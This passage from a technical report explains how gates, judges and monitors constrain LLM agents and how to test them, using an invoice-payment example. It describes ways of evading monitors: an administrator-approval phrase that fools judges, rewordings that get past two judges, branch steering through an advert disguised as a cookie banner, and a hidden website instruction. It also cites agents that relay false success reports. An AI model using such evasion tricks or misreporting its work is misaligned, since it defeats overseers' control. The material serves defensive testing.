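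However, monitors that work by ending a run can't enforce every safety property. "The company pays every invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, because on day 31 a violation is visible and permanent. But ending the run doesn't prevent the violation, because time keeps passing. Schneider makes the same point about a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. If the limit is in program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it because a stopped program takes no more steps, although the user still doesn't get the resource.

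A runtime monitor also cannot check secrecy by observing a single run, because whether a reply to a supplier reveals the company's cash forecast depends on what the reply would have been with a different forecast. The noninterference theorem for LLMbda therefore compares two situations. A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding an agent from sending emails after it reads the forecast, but this also blocks harmless replies.

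### Holding an action back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) gave the monitor more power with the edit automaton, which can suppress an action, keep it and insert it later, or insert an action that the program never requested. They also required the monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves the effect of compliant runs unchanged. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce almost any rule by outputting nothing, "but often not in a useful manner", as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) put it in *Edit Automata*.

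An edit automaton can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", which is not a safety property. Suppose an employee confirms payments at some point after the agent orders them:

1. The payments agent orders €18,400 for Marlow. The monitor keeps the order and tells the agent that the payment succeeded.
2. The agent carries on with other work.
3. If the employee confirms the payment, the monitor sends the money and then records the confirmation.
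4. If no confirmation comes, the money never leaves, so no unconfirmed payment exists.

A gate has to decide at step 1, before it can know whether the employee will confirm the payment. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the run has broken the rule and the money is gone. If it refuses, it also stops payments that the employee would have confirmed. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that no gate on irreversible actions can be both sound and transparent for this rule, even if the gate can replace the payment with another action or decide at random.

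Holding actions back works only if nothing later in the run depends on their real effects. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email and then wait for the reply. If the confirmation in the example were Marlow's receipt, it would never arrive while the monitor held the money.

Overlapping duties can also block a monitor that releases only complete histories. If the agent always orders a new payment before the employee has confirmed the last one, the history is never complete, and the monitor would wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues show this for resources that a program opens and closes in overlapping pairs. Their proof requires the monitor to reproduce a compliant run exactly, but the order of unrelated payments seldom matters, so a company could probably avoid the problem by releasing each payment with its own confirmation.

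| Rule | Can a gate enforce it? | Can a monitor that holds back and inserts actions enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment goes to an unconfirmed account | Yes | Yes |
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | No | Yes, if the confirmation doesn't depend on the money arriving |
| The company pays every invoice within 30 days | No | Only if it can make the payment itself |
| Replies to suppliers reveal nothing about the cash forecast | Only through a stricter rule | Only through a stricter rule |

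Often the simplest solution is to change the rule. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. Under this rule, the company can no longer pay first and confirm afterwards.

### What a gate can enforce with reliable facts

Ray shows that a gate whose facts are always right can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to determine, after every action, whether the run is still acceptable. It can enforce no other rules, except the degenerate rule that no run satisfies.

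A gate can enforce any safety property by keeping track of the run so far, working out what each proposed action would lead to, and refusing any action that would complete a violation. A transparent gate cannot enforce a rule that is not a safety property, because such a rule has at least one bad run whose every beginning could still have turned into a good run. The gate has to allow each step of that run, since the run might still turn out to be good, and so it lets the whole bad run through.

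*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind and uses the proof checker Lean to verify that the gate allows a call only if the written policy does. This guarantee holds only if the gate's data match the real records and no call that matters bypasses the gate. The proof also does not cover harm that the policy permits. In tests on a set of prompt injections, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and the remaining attacks presumably succeeded through actions that the policy allowed. That policy gave the agents no permission to change anything, and their success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

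### Spending caps and rules that defy analysis

Before switching on a new rule, a company might want to check whether any sequence of actions could break it, because a rule that nothing can break probably contains a mistake. Ray shows that a program can always answer this question for some kinds of rule and that no program can for others, depending on how the rules count.

For the rule "no supplier receives more than €50,000 a day", all totals above €50,000 are equivalent, because a supplier's total only rises during the day. If the system counts in whole euros, the analysis needs only 50,002 values (0 to 50,000, plus "over"). Suppliers don't affect each other's totals, so if a supplier can exceed the cap, it can do so with no other suppliers present. The analysis therefore has to examine only one supplier, however many the company has. Each day gets a new counter, so no counter has to be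 reset, but the gate needs a trustworthy clock.

Ray proves that rules of this type are in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The search can still take a long time. PSPACE also includes rules such as "no emails after the user withdraws access".

If rules can use two counters that go up and down, and can test whether a counter is at zero, they can imitate any computer program. Someone could then write a rule that a run can break only if a certain program halts. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts, so no method can tell for every such rule whether a run could break it.

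Ordinary business rules can fall outside the class that Ray proves analysable. For example, a refund can lower the counter that tracks a supplier's total, and the rule "never pay a supplier more than it has invoiced" compares two counters. These particular rules may still be analysable, since the impossibility result concerns all rules of the wider kind together. A gate can also still enforce them, because at each call it only has to update its counters and compare them.

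### The trade-off between false blocks and misses

Many rules depend on a judgement about text, so the gate can act on wrong facts. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, found that a gate can then hurt performance instead of improving it. In projects where the system had receipts for completed steps, a gate that refused repeated, cancelled or premature steps raised a large model's success rate from 38% to 98%. On another benchmark, where the right moment to act depended on recognising a cue in free text, a smaller model did worse with the system's judgement enforced than with a plain transcript.

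A judge usually returns a score, and the gate blocks calls above a threshold. Suppose that a judge scores each call low, medium or high. Of the violating calls, 80% score high, 15% medium and 5% low. Of the compliant calls, 0.5% score high, 1.5% medium and 98% low. The company can then choose among these settings:

| The gate blocks | Violations missed | Compliant calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
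| High scores | 20% | 0.5% |
| High and medium scores | 5% | 2% |
| High and medium scores, and a random fifth of low scores | 4% | 21.6% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% |

The best settings form a curve when false blocks are plotted against missed violations. Reducing misses adds few false blocks at first but many later, and going from 5% to 4% of violations missed multiplies the false blocks by more than ten. The curve comes from blocking the scores that most strongly indicate a violation first. A high score is 160 times as common among violating calls as among compliant ones, a medium score 10 times as common, and a low score about a twentieth as common. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other way of using the same scores gives fewer false blocks at a given miss rate.

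A second program that receives only these scores therefore can't improve on the curve, because it can't distinguish two calls with the same score. Ray extends the point to whatever information a judge receives. No judge or group of judges that reads only the email and trace can beat the best curve possible from that information. A real judge may fall well short of that limit, so a better judge could still outperform it on the same text.

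Additional information can raise the limit on what a check can detect, though small models may hardly use it. Ray made 123 pairs of tool calls with identical text. In one version of each pair the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output. A judge that sees only the call must score both versions the same. When judges were also given the source of the instruction, one with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs, and one with half a billion did so in none.

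### Two violations in 200 calls

Suppose the company chooses the setting that misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of compliant calls. An agent makes 200 calls in a run, and two of them break a rule. If the judge's errors are independent, it catches both violations in about 90% of runs (0.95 × 0.95) and misses at least one in the other 10%. The gate also blocks about four compliant calls in an average run (198 × 0.02), and only about 2% of runs have no false blocks.

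To reduce the share of runs with a miss to 1%, the judge would have to miss only about 0.5% of violations. With the scores in the table, the gate could do this only by blocking about 90% of compliant calls. An attacker can also increase the number of violations. With 20 violating calls in a run instead of two, the chance of at least one miss rises from 10% to 64%.

Dependence between errors changes how they cluster but not the averages, which stay at 0.1 misses and about four false blocks per run. If both violations are payments to the same fraudster with the same cover story, the judge may miss both or neither. If it always does one or the other, 5% of runs contain a miss, and each of those contains two. If the misses never coincide, 10% of runs contain a miss, almost the same as when errors are independent.

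Clustering matters more for false blocks. At the extreme, the gate could block all 198 compliant calls in 2% of runs and none in the others. The average would still be about four false blocks per run, but in a few runs the agent could not make any compliant calls. Those runs might all involve one supplier whose invoices use unusual wording.

The same question arises when a company adds a second judge and blocks a call if either judge objects. If each judge misses 5% of violations and their errors are independent, both would miss only 0.25%. Without independence, both could miss anywhere from 0% to 5%, while false blocks would be between 2% and 4%. In one of Ray's tests, a single rewording got past both a 32-billion and a 70-billion-parameter judge on 41% of 34 malicious instructions. The test used instructions that a judge had originally flagged and the best of 12 rewordings, so 41% is not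 a general rate. But the result suggests that judges reading the same text share mistakes, as voting agents do.

### Why blocking changes the error rates

All these calculations assume that the calls stay the same whatever the gate does, but a refused agent usually tries something else.

Ray uses two simple systems to show that logs recorded without a gate aren't enough to predict how many compliant calls a gate will block. In both systems, the agent's first call breaks a rule half the time, and the judge gives every call the same score, so the scores can't be used to distinguish violations from compliant calls. If the gate allows the first call, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, the agent's next call is harmless in system A but breaks a rule half the time in system B. Without a gate, the two systems therefore produce identical logs. To prevent all violations, however,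 a gate has to block one call in system A and two in system B, which means blocking an average of 0.5 compliant calls in A and 1 in B.

Detecting this difference requires either running the agent with the gate on or having a reliable model of how it reacts to refusals, because no analysis of the ungated logs could reveal it. With such a model, Ray shows how to calculate the best possible gate, which may need to store its earlier decisions. In a worked model with one retry, all retries get the same score, but a retry is a violation 60% of the time after a suspicious first call and 2% of the time after an ordinary one. If no more than 5% of runs may contain a missed violation, a gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 non-violating calls per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

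The wording of a refusal can also change what an agent does next. When Sankar and colleagues told the agent which rule it had broken and gave it a hint, it repeated fewer blocked calls than after a bare refusal and corrected 48 actions instead of 34. A miss rate measured with one kind of refusal message may therefore not hold for another.

Ray tested the effect on a working agent by running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on AgentDojo with and without judges as gates. Every run contained a prompt injection.

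| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded, out of 949 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks by blocking more than three-quarters of all calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's reduction in attacks could be due to chance. A third judge, Gemma-2-9B, had done fairly well at rating single instructions, but as a gate it did not significantly reduce attacks at any of three thresholds. On the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls and lowered successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

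In a repeat of 389 runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking leads agents into new violations. That is plausible, but some of them may be due to ordinary variation between runs, since successful attacks without any gate fell from 45 to 38 when he repeated the same tasks. The experiment covers one weak agent and a few thresholds, so it doesn't show how well the best gate could perform.

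### What a conformal certificate promises

A company that can't rule out misses may still want a guaranteed limit on them. Conformal calibration, a statistical method for setting thresholds, offers one without any assumption about how the judge's scores are distributed. For a limit of 5% on a single call, it works like this:

1. The company collects 99 calls that are known to break the rule, and the judge scores them.
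2. It sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest.
3. The gate blocks every call that scores at or above the threshold.

If the next violating call comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold in at most five of them, so the gate misses it with a probability of at most 5%. In general, with n examples and a limit τ (tau), the threshold is the score in place k from the bottom, where

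k = ⌊(n + 1) · τ⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down.

The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the company might have collected, so with an unlucky set the true miss rate can be higher than 5%. It also depends on exchangeability, which means the examples and the future violations are so alike that their order carries no information. Last year's frauds may not meet this condition if fraudsters have changed their methods. The gate can also break the condition if its refusals lead the agent to kinds of violations the examples don't include.

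The certificate doesn't limit false blocks. If k is 0, no threshold is low enough and the gate has to block every call, which still satisfies the certificate because no violation gets through. This happens easily in long runs, because the basic method keeps the chance of a miss in the whole run below δ (delta) by dividing δ by the number of calls. If δ is 10% and a run has 200 calls, the limit for each call is 0.05%, and the company needs at least 1,999 examples of violations to avoid blocking everything.

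Calibrating on whole runs removes the division by 200, so nine recorded runs could be enough for a limit of 10%. But the recorded runs have to be exchangeable with future ones, which is a stronger requirement and is harder to meet if the company recorded them without the gate.

Ray tested the method on 23 judges using 132 instructions from AgentDojo, counting the 35 that were attackers' goals as violations. With a 5% limit on missed violations, every judge's gate blocked everything, because only half of the 35 violations were available for setting the threshold, and that was too few. With a 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of compliant instructions. With a 20% limit, it missed about 14% of violations, but the true rate could have been as high as 26%.

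The judges would probably perform better on real calls than on these instructions. They received only a sentence, without the trace, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless unless their source is known. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge met the 10% limit with 3% false blocks, but that set is small and its calls seem to have been easier to classify.

Attackers can void the certificate without changing what a call does, because they can influence the text the judge reads. Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's approval to each of the 35 malicious instructions and kept the threshold fixed. The miss rate clearly rose for 8 of the 11 judges in this test, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 23% to 80%. The change could be chance for the other three, including two Claude models that missed fewer violations with the phrase.

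If a company knew the most that any rewording could add to the miss rate, it could set a stricter threshold and keep its guarantee. Over 200 calls with a 10% limit, that maximum would have to be below 0.05 percentage points per call, and nobody has a method to verify such a bound for free text. Rewording does not affect the €50,000 cap, which depends only on the supplier, the amount and the date.

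## Testing the safeguards

A spending cap doesn't work if its running total is wrong or if a second program can reach the bank. A company can look for such gaps by fault injection, introducing errors on purpose and recording what happens. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), engineers first used it to imitate hardware faults and later applied it to live online services under the name "chaos engineering". Fault injection suits cascading failures because many of them are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

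### Planting a fault

The tester needs a copy of the invoice system with a simulated bank. The procedure is:

1. Run a task with a known correct result and no fault.
2. Plant one fault at one point and run the same task again with the same settings.
3. Compare the two traces and list every agent, file and outside system that used the faulty data.
4. Record where the fault stopped, which safeguard stopped it and what damage remained.
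5. Repeat both runs several times, because a model's output varies, then move the fault to another point.

| Fault | How to plant it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Change Marlow's account from 2291 to 7740 in the reading agent's record | The payment tool refuses, and the supplier file keeps 2291 |
| Failed tool | Make the ledger tool report success without saving anything | The reporting agent reads the ledger back and reports the missing entry |
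| Compromised message | Tell the payments agent, in the planning agent's name, that a manager has approved 7740 | The gate looks up the approval, finds none and refuses |
| Lost monitor | Stop the gate, or cut its connection to the supplier file | No payment leaves, and staff receive an alert |

A wrong value injected in a test should have the right format, or the test will only exercise the format check. The experiments in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) use such values and compare each faulty run with a clean run of the same task. Agents also seem to handle plausible bad data worse than obvious failures. In tests with *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool that alters the responses agents receive, five agent configurations passed on average 8.6 to 10 of 10 runs with faults in tool execution, depending on the fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 with faults in data quality.

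Past incidents are a good source of realistic faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its faults on 57,240 discussion threads from open-source projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. In 1,350 runs, the larger of two models kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, so a bigger model won't necessarily cope better.

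The tester should plant some faults at a single agent and others in data that all agents share, since Yu and colleagues found that shared errors did much more damage. The tester should also label each planted fault in the test records to distinguish it from real faults, and hide these labels from the agents and monitors. If a run crashes because of a bug in the test software, the tester should exclude it and report the exclusion. Otherwise, a payment that never happened because the test crashed could be counted as one the gate blocked.

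### Following it to where it stops

*Airlock* (2026) gives a rule for tracing a fault forward: a step is contaminated if the fault began there or if the step used data that was already contaminated. If the bad value 7740 enters the supplier file at noon, a payment that relied on the file at nine that morning is not suspect. When the tester has only a symptom, such as a wrong payment, the search goes backward to possible origins and then forward from each of them.

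Measuring contamination only at the first agent can understate its spread. For an experiment in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), researchers planted a fault at the first of four agents. That agent produced contaminated output in 40 of 100 runs, but the last agent did so in 75. When the researchers added a step that checked outputs between agents, contamination of the final output fell to zero.

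A block also leaves earlier damage in place, such as a false entry in the supplier file. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) shows how such damage can spread. A second agent that read the first agent's notes repeated the first agent's unsafe decision in 42 of 62 runs. With a filter on what the second agent retrieved, the number fell to 13.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) tests how agents respond when a tool reports success but saves nothing. In its airline tasks, taken from tau-bench, an agent might tell a customer that it had changed a flight when the booking was still the same. Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. They had seen evidence against it beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs, saw the evidence afterward in 27, and never saw it in 57. Most of the agents had therefore failed to look for a contradiction rather than ignored one. In a related test,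 removing a cue to read the booking back raised the number of runs with this error from 76 of 115 to all 115.

He and colleagues recommend recording separately whether the agent avoided the error, whether it later corrected its statement, and whether anyone repaired the outside effects. In 26 of the 27 late cases, the agent no longer endorsed the false claim at the end, but the customer had already received wrong information.

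Software can help read the traces, but people should check a sample. In just 51% of cases, the best automated method that He and colleagues tested found the exact step where an agent first relied on the fault. One automated judge also reported reliance in 16 of 20 faulty runs where the agent had not relied on the fault, apparently because the judge detected the fault rather than any reliance on it.

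### The March 2026 framework

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, combine rules on traces, planted faults and a gate on actions in one test method. Their definition of containment has three conditions. If a fault occurs at step t, then

- the system detects it at some step t′, no later than t + w,
- the system responds at some step t″, between t′ and t′ + w′, for example by retrying, replanning or asking a person, and
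- the final output and the whole trace satisfy all the relevant rules.

The company chooses the limits w and w′. With w = 3 and w′ = 2, a wrong account number that enters at step 4 must trigger an alert by step 7. If the alert comes at step 6, the response must follow by step 8. The containment rate is the share of planted faults that meet all three conditions.

The March 2026 paper by Paduraru and colleagues reports no experiments, though they say a full empirical study is ongoing. The framework offers usable definitions but no evidence yet that it finds more problems than other methods.

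A company needs several measures, because each can look good while the system does harm.

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Share of planted faults that meet the three conditions | Harm that no rule covers, and the size of each escape |
| Steps from fault to detection | Steps between the fault and the first alert | Faults that nobody detects, and payments made in between |
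| False-block rate | Share of compliant actions that the gate refuses | Whether the refusals fall on one supplier, and whether the agent recovers |
| Miss rate | Share of violating actions that the gate lets through | Kinds of violation missing from the test, and the money lost |
| Task success | Share of tasks with the correct result | Rules that the agent broke along the way |

Average time to detection covers only the faults that the system detects, so the report must also give the number it never detects. If the system detects five faults after one step each and never detects another five, the average is still one step. The false-block rate can also mislead. A gate like the one on baggage changes, which was right in only 2 of 42 refusals, can still have a low false-block rate if the agent makes thousands of compliant calls.

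A gate's miss rate depends on whether requests for human review count as catches. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested gates on 560 actions that the gates should have blocked. One judge missed 9.8% of the actions if requests for review did not count as catches, and 1.4% if they did, though the lower figure makes sense only if someone reads the requests.

A task can count as successful even when the agent skipped a required check or repeated an action. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), an ordinary agent skipped a required check before 25.4% of its changes in successful airline tasks and 47.6% in successful retail tasks. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), researchers forced a program to stop and recover in 60 runs. The program reported success in all 60, even though it carried out the same action twice in some of them. The tester of a payment system should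 therefore count the payments at the simulated bank.

### Running the same tasks with and without safeguards

The company should run the same tasks with and without a safeguard to measure what it contributes. Paduraru and colleagues propose comparing four versions of a system: one without a gate, one with a gate, one that also limits what each agent may do, and one that also sends riskier actions to stricter checks. Each version runs under normal conditions, with planted faults, and with small changes that a search program selects because they break rules.

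The company needs the normal runs to measure how much the safeguards hinder the agent when nothing is wrong. The agent also has to run live in every version, because blocking an action changes what it does next. With 40 tasks, three conditions, four versions and five repetitions, the company needs 2,400 runs. It can start with fewer versions, but dropping the repetitions would make it hard to distinguish a safeguard's effect from ordinary variation.

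A fixed set of attacks overstates protection against an attacker who adapts to the safeguards.

### Auditing each rule

An overall miss rate can hide a rule that catches no violations, so the tester should report results for each rule and try calls on both sides of its limit. For a limit of €20,000 per payment, the cases could include €20,000, €20,001, and a payment order with no amount. The tester can't audit a rule about approvals if the trace has no field for approvals.

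The tests also need testing. In mutation testing, the tester deliberately damages a rule and checks whether any test fails. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) applies this to an airline agent, for example by deleting its 24-hour cancellation rule or reversing a condition. For each change, the researchers count the test scenarios that involve the altered part. If no scenario does, a perfect test score provides no evidence about that rule.

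The number of tests a system passes is a poor measure of how well those tests check its safeguards. The system in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* passed all 43 of its tests. When the researchers switched off its five protections one at a time, 15 tests failed for one protection but only two for each of two others. The paper also notes that several tests covered the same function and that five changes are too few to establish that the tests are adequate.

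Extra permissions are particularly easy to miss. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes software that converts written policy into permissions and then verifies the result. At first, the verifier detected none of the permissions that researchers had wrongly added, because it derived its tests from sentences in the policy and no sentence mentioned them. After the researchers required every permission to trace back to a sentence, the verifier detected all the extra ones. In the invoice system, a test that the payments agent can pay Marlow would pass even if the planning agent could pay Marlow too, so someone also has to test that the planning agent cannot.

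A mutation test covers only the parts of the system the tester knows about. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an authorization layer rejected all 24 deliberately damaged configurations, but the paper cautions that this doesn't establish that the list of routes matches the deployed system. If a company leaves a nightly payment-upload program off the list, the authorization layer could pass every test while that program sends money without authorization.

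### No escapes in 300 runs

Suppose the company plants a fault in each of 300 independent runs and none escapes. If the true escape rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that would still produce no escapes 5% of the time, the company solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The company can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the escape rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a system that meets 5,000 such faults a year would let about 50 through. When no faults escape, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so the company would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to bring that limit down to 0.1%.

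Paduraru and colleagues suggest reporting Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals, two standard ways to express uncertainty about a proportion. The usual 95% Clopper–Pearson interval here runs from 0% to 1.2%. Its upper end is slightly higher than a one-sided 95% bound because the method reserves half of the 5% error for the lower end, even when the observed rate is zero.

Repeating the same tasks weakens the result. If the 300 runs are 15 tasks run 20 times each, and the task alone determines whether a fault escapes, the company has only 15 independent observations. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. Real runs will usually fall between this case and full independence. The limit applies only to faults like those in the test, in roughly the same mix.

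### When layers fail together

As with two judges, any two layers that each miss 5% of violations jointly miss only 0.25% if their failures are independent.

Suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures have a common cause that disables both. Both layers then miss 0.2 × 5% = 1% of violations because of that cause. Each layer misses another 4% independently, and these misses coincide in about 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of cases. The joint miss rate is therefore about 1.2%, more than four times the 0.25% for fully independent layers. Reliability engineers call the common share, here 0.2, the beta factor.

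Almost all of the 1.2% comes from the common cause. Halving each layer's separate failures from 4% to 2% would lower the joint rate only to about 1.04%, while halving the common failures would lower it to about 0.66%.

In Yang's measurements, the choice of layers strongly affected how many of the 560 actions both layers missed. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. When a judge that missed 10.5% was paired with a set of fixed text-matching rules that missed 13.4%, both missed the same 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%. Judges from different companies shared about as many misses as judges from the same company.

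Adding fixed rules doesn't always help this much. On cloud and infrastructure tasks, which the rules were not designed for, they missed 52.9% of the actions. All 560 actions came from the project that produced the rules. On another team's set of risky commands, the rules and judges failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent, though less often than pairs of judges did. Yang added rules that reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the new rules caught no additional actions that any group of three judges had missed. The company therefore has to test the complete stack, because scores for separate layers don't show how often the layers fail together.

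Similar failures occur in ordinary software. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that people had written independently often failed on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites recent work in which programs written by different AI models did the same, and a majority vote of five improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

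Agent systems have several common causes that a reviewer can look for.

| What the layers share | How they could fail together | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Two judges believe the same fraudulent email | Replace one judge with a check in ordinary code |
| The same trace | A planted line misleads both layers, or both miss an unrecorded call | Have one layer use the bank's records |
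| The same credentials | Someone with one stolen password disables the gate and edits the log | Give each layer its own account and limited rights |
| The same administrator | One person makes the same mistake in both sets of rules | Have a second person review changes |

A tester can look for a common cause of failure by disabling the shared part and checking every layer that depends on it. If cutting off the supplier file stops both the gate and the alert that should report the gate's failure, the company can't count them as two independent safeguards.

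### Signs that a safeguard has stopped working

**Rules that never fire.** If the rule on unconfirmed accounts hasn't blocked anything for six months, there may have been no violations. The gate may also have stopped running, or someone may have renamed the payment tool so that the rule no longer recognises it. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) recommends asking whether a check can pass without executing, and whether anyone has shown that it can fire in the current run and on the current machine. The company can answer the second question by regularly sending the gate a forbidden payment order that can reach only the simulated bank.

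Some of the gates Bhardwaj and colleagues tested would also pass if an agent deleted what they were meant to check. The researchers' remedy is to require a minimum number of items. For example, if every payment on a list needs an approval, the company could take that minimum from an independent record of the invoices due that day.

If a manager approves requests in two seconds each, that suggests nobody is reading them. Approving all 400 requests in a month is weaker evidence, because all of them may have been proper. To check, the company can occasionally insert a request with an obvious fault, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and make sure that approving it moves no money. Managers should know that these tests happen, but not when.

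**Calls missing from the log** If the bank lists 412 payments and the gate's log contains decisions on only 409 of them, three payments may have bypassed the gate. The agent's own report can't establish whether they did. *ContractBench* (2026) scores agents using the server's log of requests rather than the agents' descriptions of what they did. A company can likewise check payments against the bank's statement, if no agent can edit it.

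A judge can also change without the company doing anything. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one series of tests, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field in the response that named the model. The company should therefore record that field for every call to a judge and repeat its planted-fault tests whenever the model changes. Paduraru and colleagues recommend storing the settings and planted faults from every failed test so that a company can rerun it after any change to a prompt, tool or rule.

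## Where the methods stop on open-ended tasks

Every test of the invoice system relies on knowing the correct result, which is that €18,400 reaches Marlow's account ending in 2291 exactly once. The task "Reduce our supplier costs this quarter" has no single correct result known in advance. The agent might renegotiate prices, combine orders, replace a supplier or cancel an unused service. Nobody can list the steps before the agent has looked at the spending, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded, since a cheaper supplier may deliver late.

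| What the safeguards assume | Paying Marlow's invoice | Reducing supplier costs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can write the rules beforehand | Pay confirmed accounts only, once per invoice | Which savings are acceptable depends on what the agent finds |
| The plan can be complete before the agent reads outside data | Look up the account, check the amount, pay | Each step depends on contracts, quotes and replies |
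| A harmful call differs visibly from a harmless one | The account number is wrong | A bad contract has the same fields as a good one |
| The builder knows the tools | Mailbox, supplier file, ledger, bank | Supplier websites, ordering portals, scripts that the agent writes |

### Planning without seeing the screen

CaMeL's planner writes its program before the agent reads any untrusted data, which works well when tools return predictable results. Many supplier portals offer no such tools, so an agent has to look at the screen and click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planner that never sees the screen can write the whole plan in advance.

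The planner writes a branch for each situation it expects. For a supplier's portal, the plan might have branches for a login page, a cookie banner, a price list and an error message. During the run, a vision model describes the screen, and a quarantined language model compares the description with a predicted condition, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The interpreter then follows the matching branch.

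As in CaMeL, text on a web page can't add a step that the planner did not write, a guarantee known as control-flow integrity. But the plans become much longer. An average plan has 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo, compared with 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. About half of an OSWorld plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses.

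According to the paper's abstract, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation. When the planner wrote five plans for each task, at least one plan worked on 62 tasks (56.9%). With a single plan, the agent solved 31 (28.4%). Achieving the higher rate in practice would require picking the right plan out of five. A company can't simply try them all on a live portal, because a failed plan may already have placed an order.

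The loss was smaller for UI-TARS, an agent model with 7 billion parameters. It solved 51 of 339 tasks with isolation and one plan per task, compared with about 60 without isolation. The choice of planner mattered more than that of the model that operated the screen. All the planners date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

An attacker can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan includes a step to close cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Checking the page's code stopped this attack on simple banners but not on a more elaborate format. Asking a second vision model to confirm each click did not reliably stop it either, and an attack that altered an advertisement's pixels evaded both checks.

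CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same call, a click at certain coordinates, might close a banner or confirm a purchase. In the supplier task, a seller could design a page that makes the vision model report the lowest price, and the agent would follow the branch for "cheapest offer found".

Vague requests make planning harder still. A plan that allows for ten independent yes-or-no conditions must cover 1,024 combinations. Foerster and colleagues found that giving the planner better instructions helps considerably, partly because routines such as closing banners recur in many tasks. But some steps can't be planned at all, such as those that depend on a supplier's reply explaining what the company must do to get a discount.

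### Permissions for a single task

When nobody can write rules for every task in advance, a language model can write them for each task as it comes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to turn the user's request into a policy that lists the tool calls the agent may make and limits their arguments. Ordinary code checks each call and refuses any that the policy does not allow. When a tool returns new information, the model can propose a new policy.

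Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A solver checks whether the proposed policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. If it does, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. In the supplier task, this might work as follows:

1. The first policy lets the agent read the ledger and the contracts.
2. The ledger shows that printing is the largest cost, so the model proposes letting the agent email printing firms. This adds a permission, and an employee has to approve it.
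3. The agent finds three suitable firms. The model proposes limiting emails to their addresses, and the solver accepts this without asking anyone.
4. One firm's website contains a hidden instruction to send Marlow's contract to another address. Even if the model falls for it and proposes adding that address, the solver detects a new permission and the employee can refuse.

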